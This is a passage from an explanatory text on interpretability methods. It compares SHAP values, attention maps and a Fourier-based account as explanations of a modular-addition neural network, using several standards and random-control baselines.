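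In the best form of the pragmatic view, which *Dead Salmons* adopts, researchers use their purpose to choose which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Facts about the model then determine which explanation is best, even if the evidence leaves several candidates.

### Three explanations of one network

SHAP, attention and Fourier analysis can all describe the modular addition network, which allows a direct comparison. The network answers 7 for 100 + 20, and the number 100 has a SHAP value of 0.496. Suppose one attention head gives 100 a weight of 0.7 and 20 a weight of 0.3. According to the Fourier analysis, the network adds by rotation at five frequencies.

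| Standard | SHAP value | Attention map | Fourier claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a stated question | yes, about average effects of the inputs | yes, about one head's weighted sum | yes, about how the network adds |
| Matches the outputs | for this pair only | makes no prediction | closely, for all pairs |
| Matches the steps | no | one step | most steps |
| Survives intervention | as an average over changes to the inputs | not without further tests | yes |
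| Beats a random control | depends on the control | unlikely | very likely |

For this pair, the average output and the two SHAP values add up to the model's output of 1 (1/113 + 0.496 + 0.496). The SHAP values are a poor guide to anything else. For example, if we know only the first number, adding its SHAP value to the average gives about 0.50, but the true expected output is still 1/113, or about 0.009.

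As a random control, we can replace the network with a table that holds a randomly chosen answer for each pair of numbers, and explain one of its answers in the same way. The two SHAP values add up to about 0.991, and since neither number tends to influence the answer more than the other, each value is roughly 0.496. This is usually within 0.01 of the trained network's value, even though the table's answers have nothing to do with addition. A different control, a network that gives the same answer for every pair, would have two SHAP values of 0.

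The attention map is an exact record of one step, so it does better than SHAP by the strict standard of matching steps. It may do worse at answering a user's question. Someone who asks whether 100 mattered more than 20 gets the right answer from the SHAP values, which are equal, but is likely to get the wrong one from the map. A network with random weights could also easily split its attention 0.7 to 0.3 for one pair, but it would be very unlikely to follow the same simple wave over all 12,769 pairs.

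The Fourier claim does well by every standard, though its account of the middle of the calculation is incomplete and disputed. We can also use it to answer the question about 100 and 20, because the scores it describes depend only on their sum. Anyone who knows the algorithm can calculate the SHAP value of 0.496, which is not enough information to recover the algorithm.

These verdicts depend on how much the claim covers, not on the use of a Fourier transform. If we claimed only that the network's embedding contains a wave of frequency 14, the claim would be exact, like the attention map, but it would describe only the first step of the computation, and we could not use it to predict outputs.
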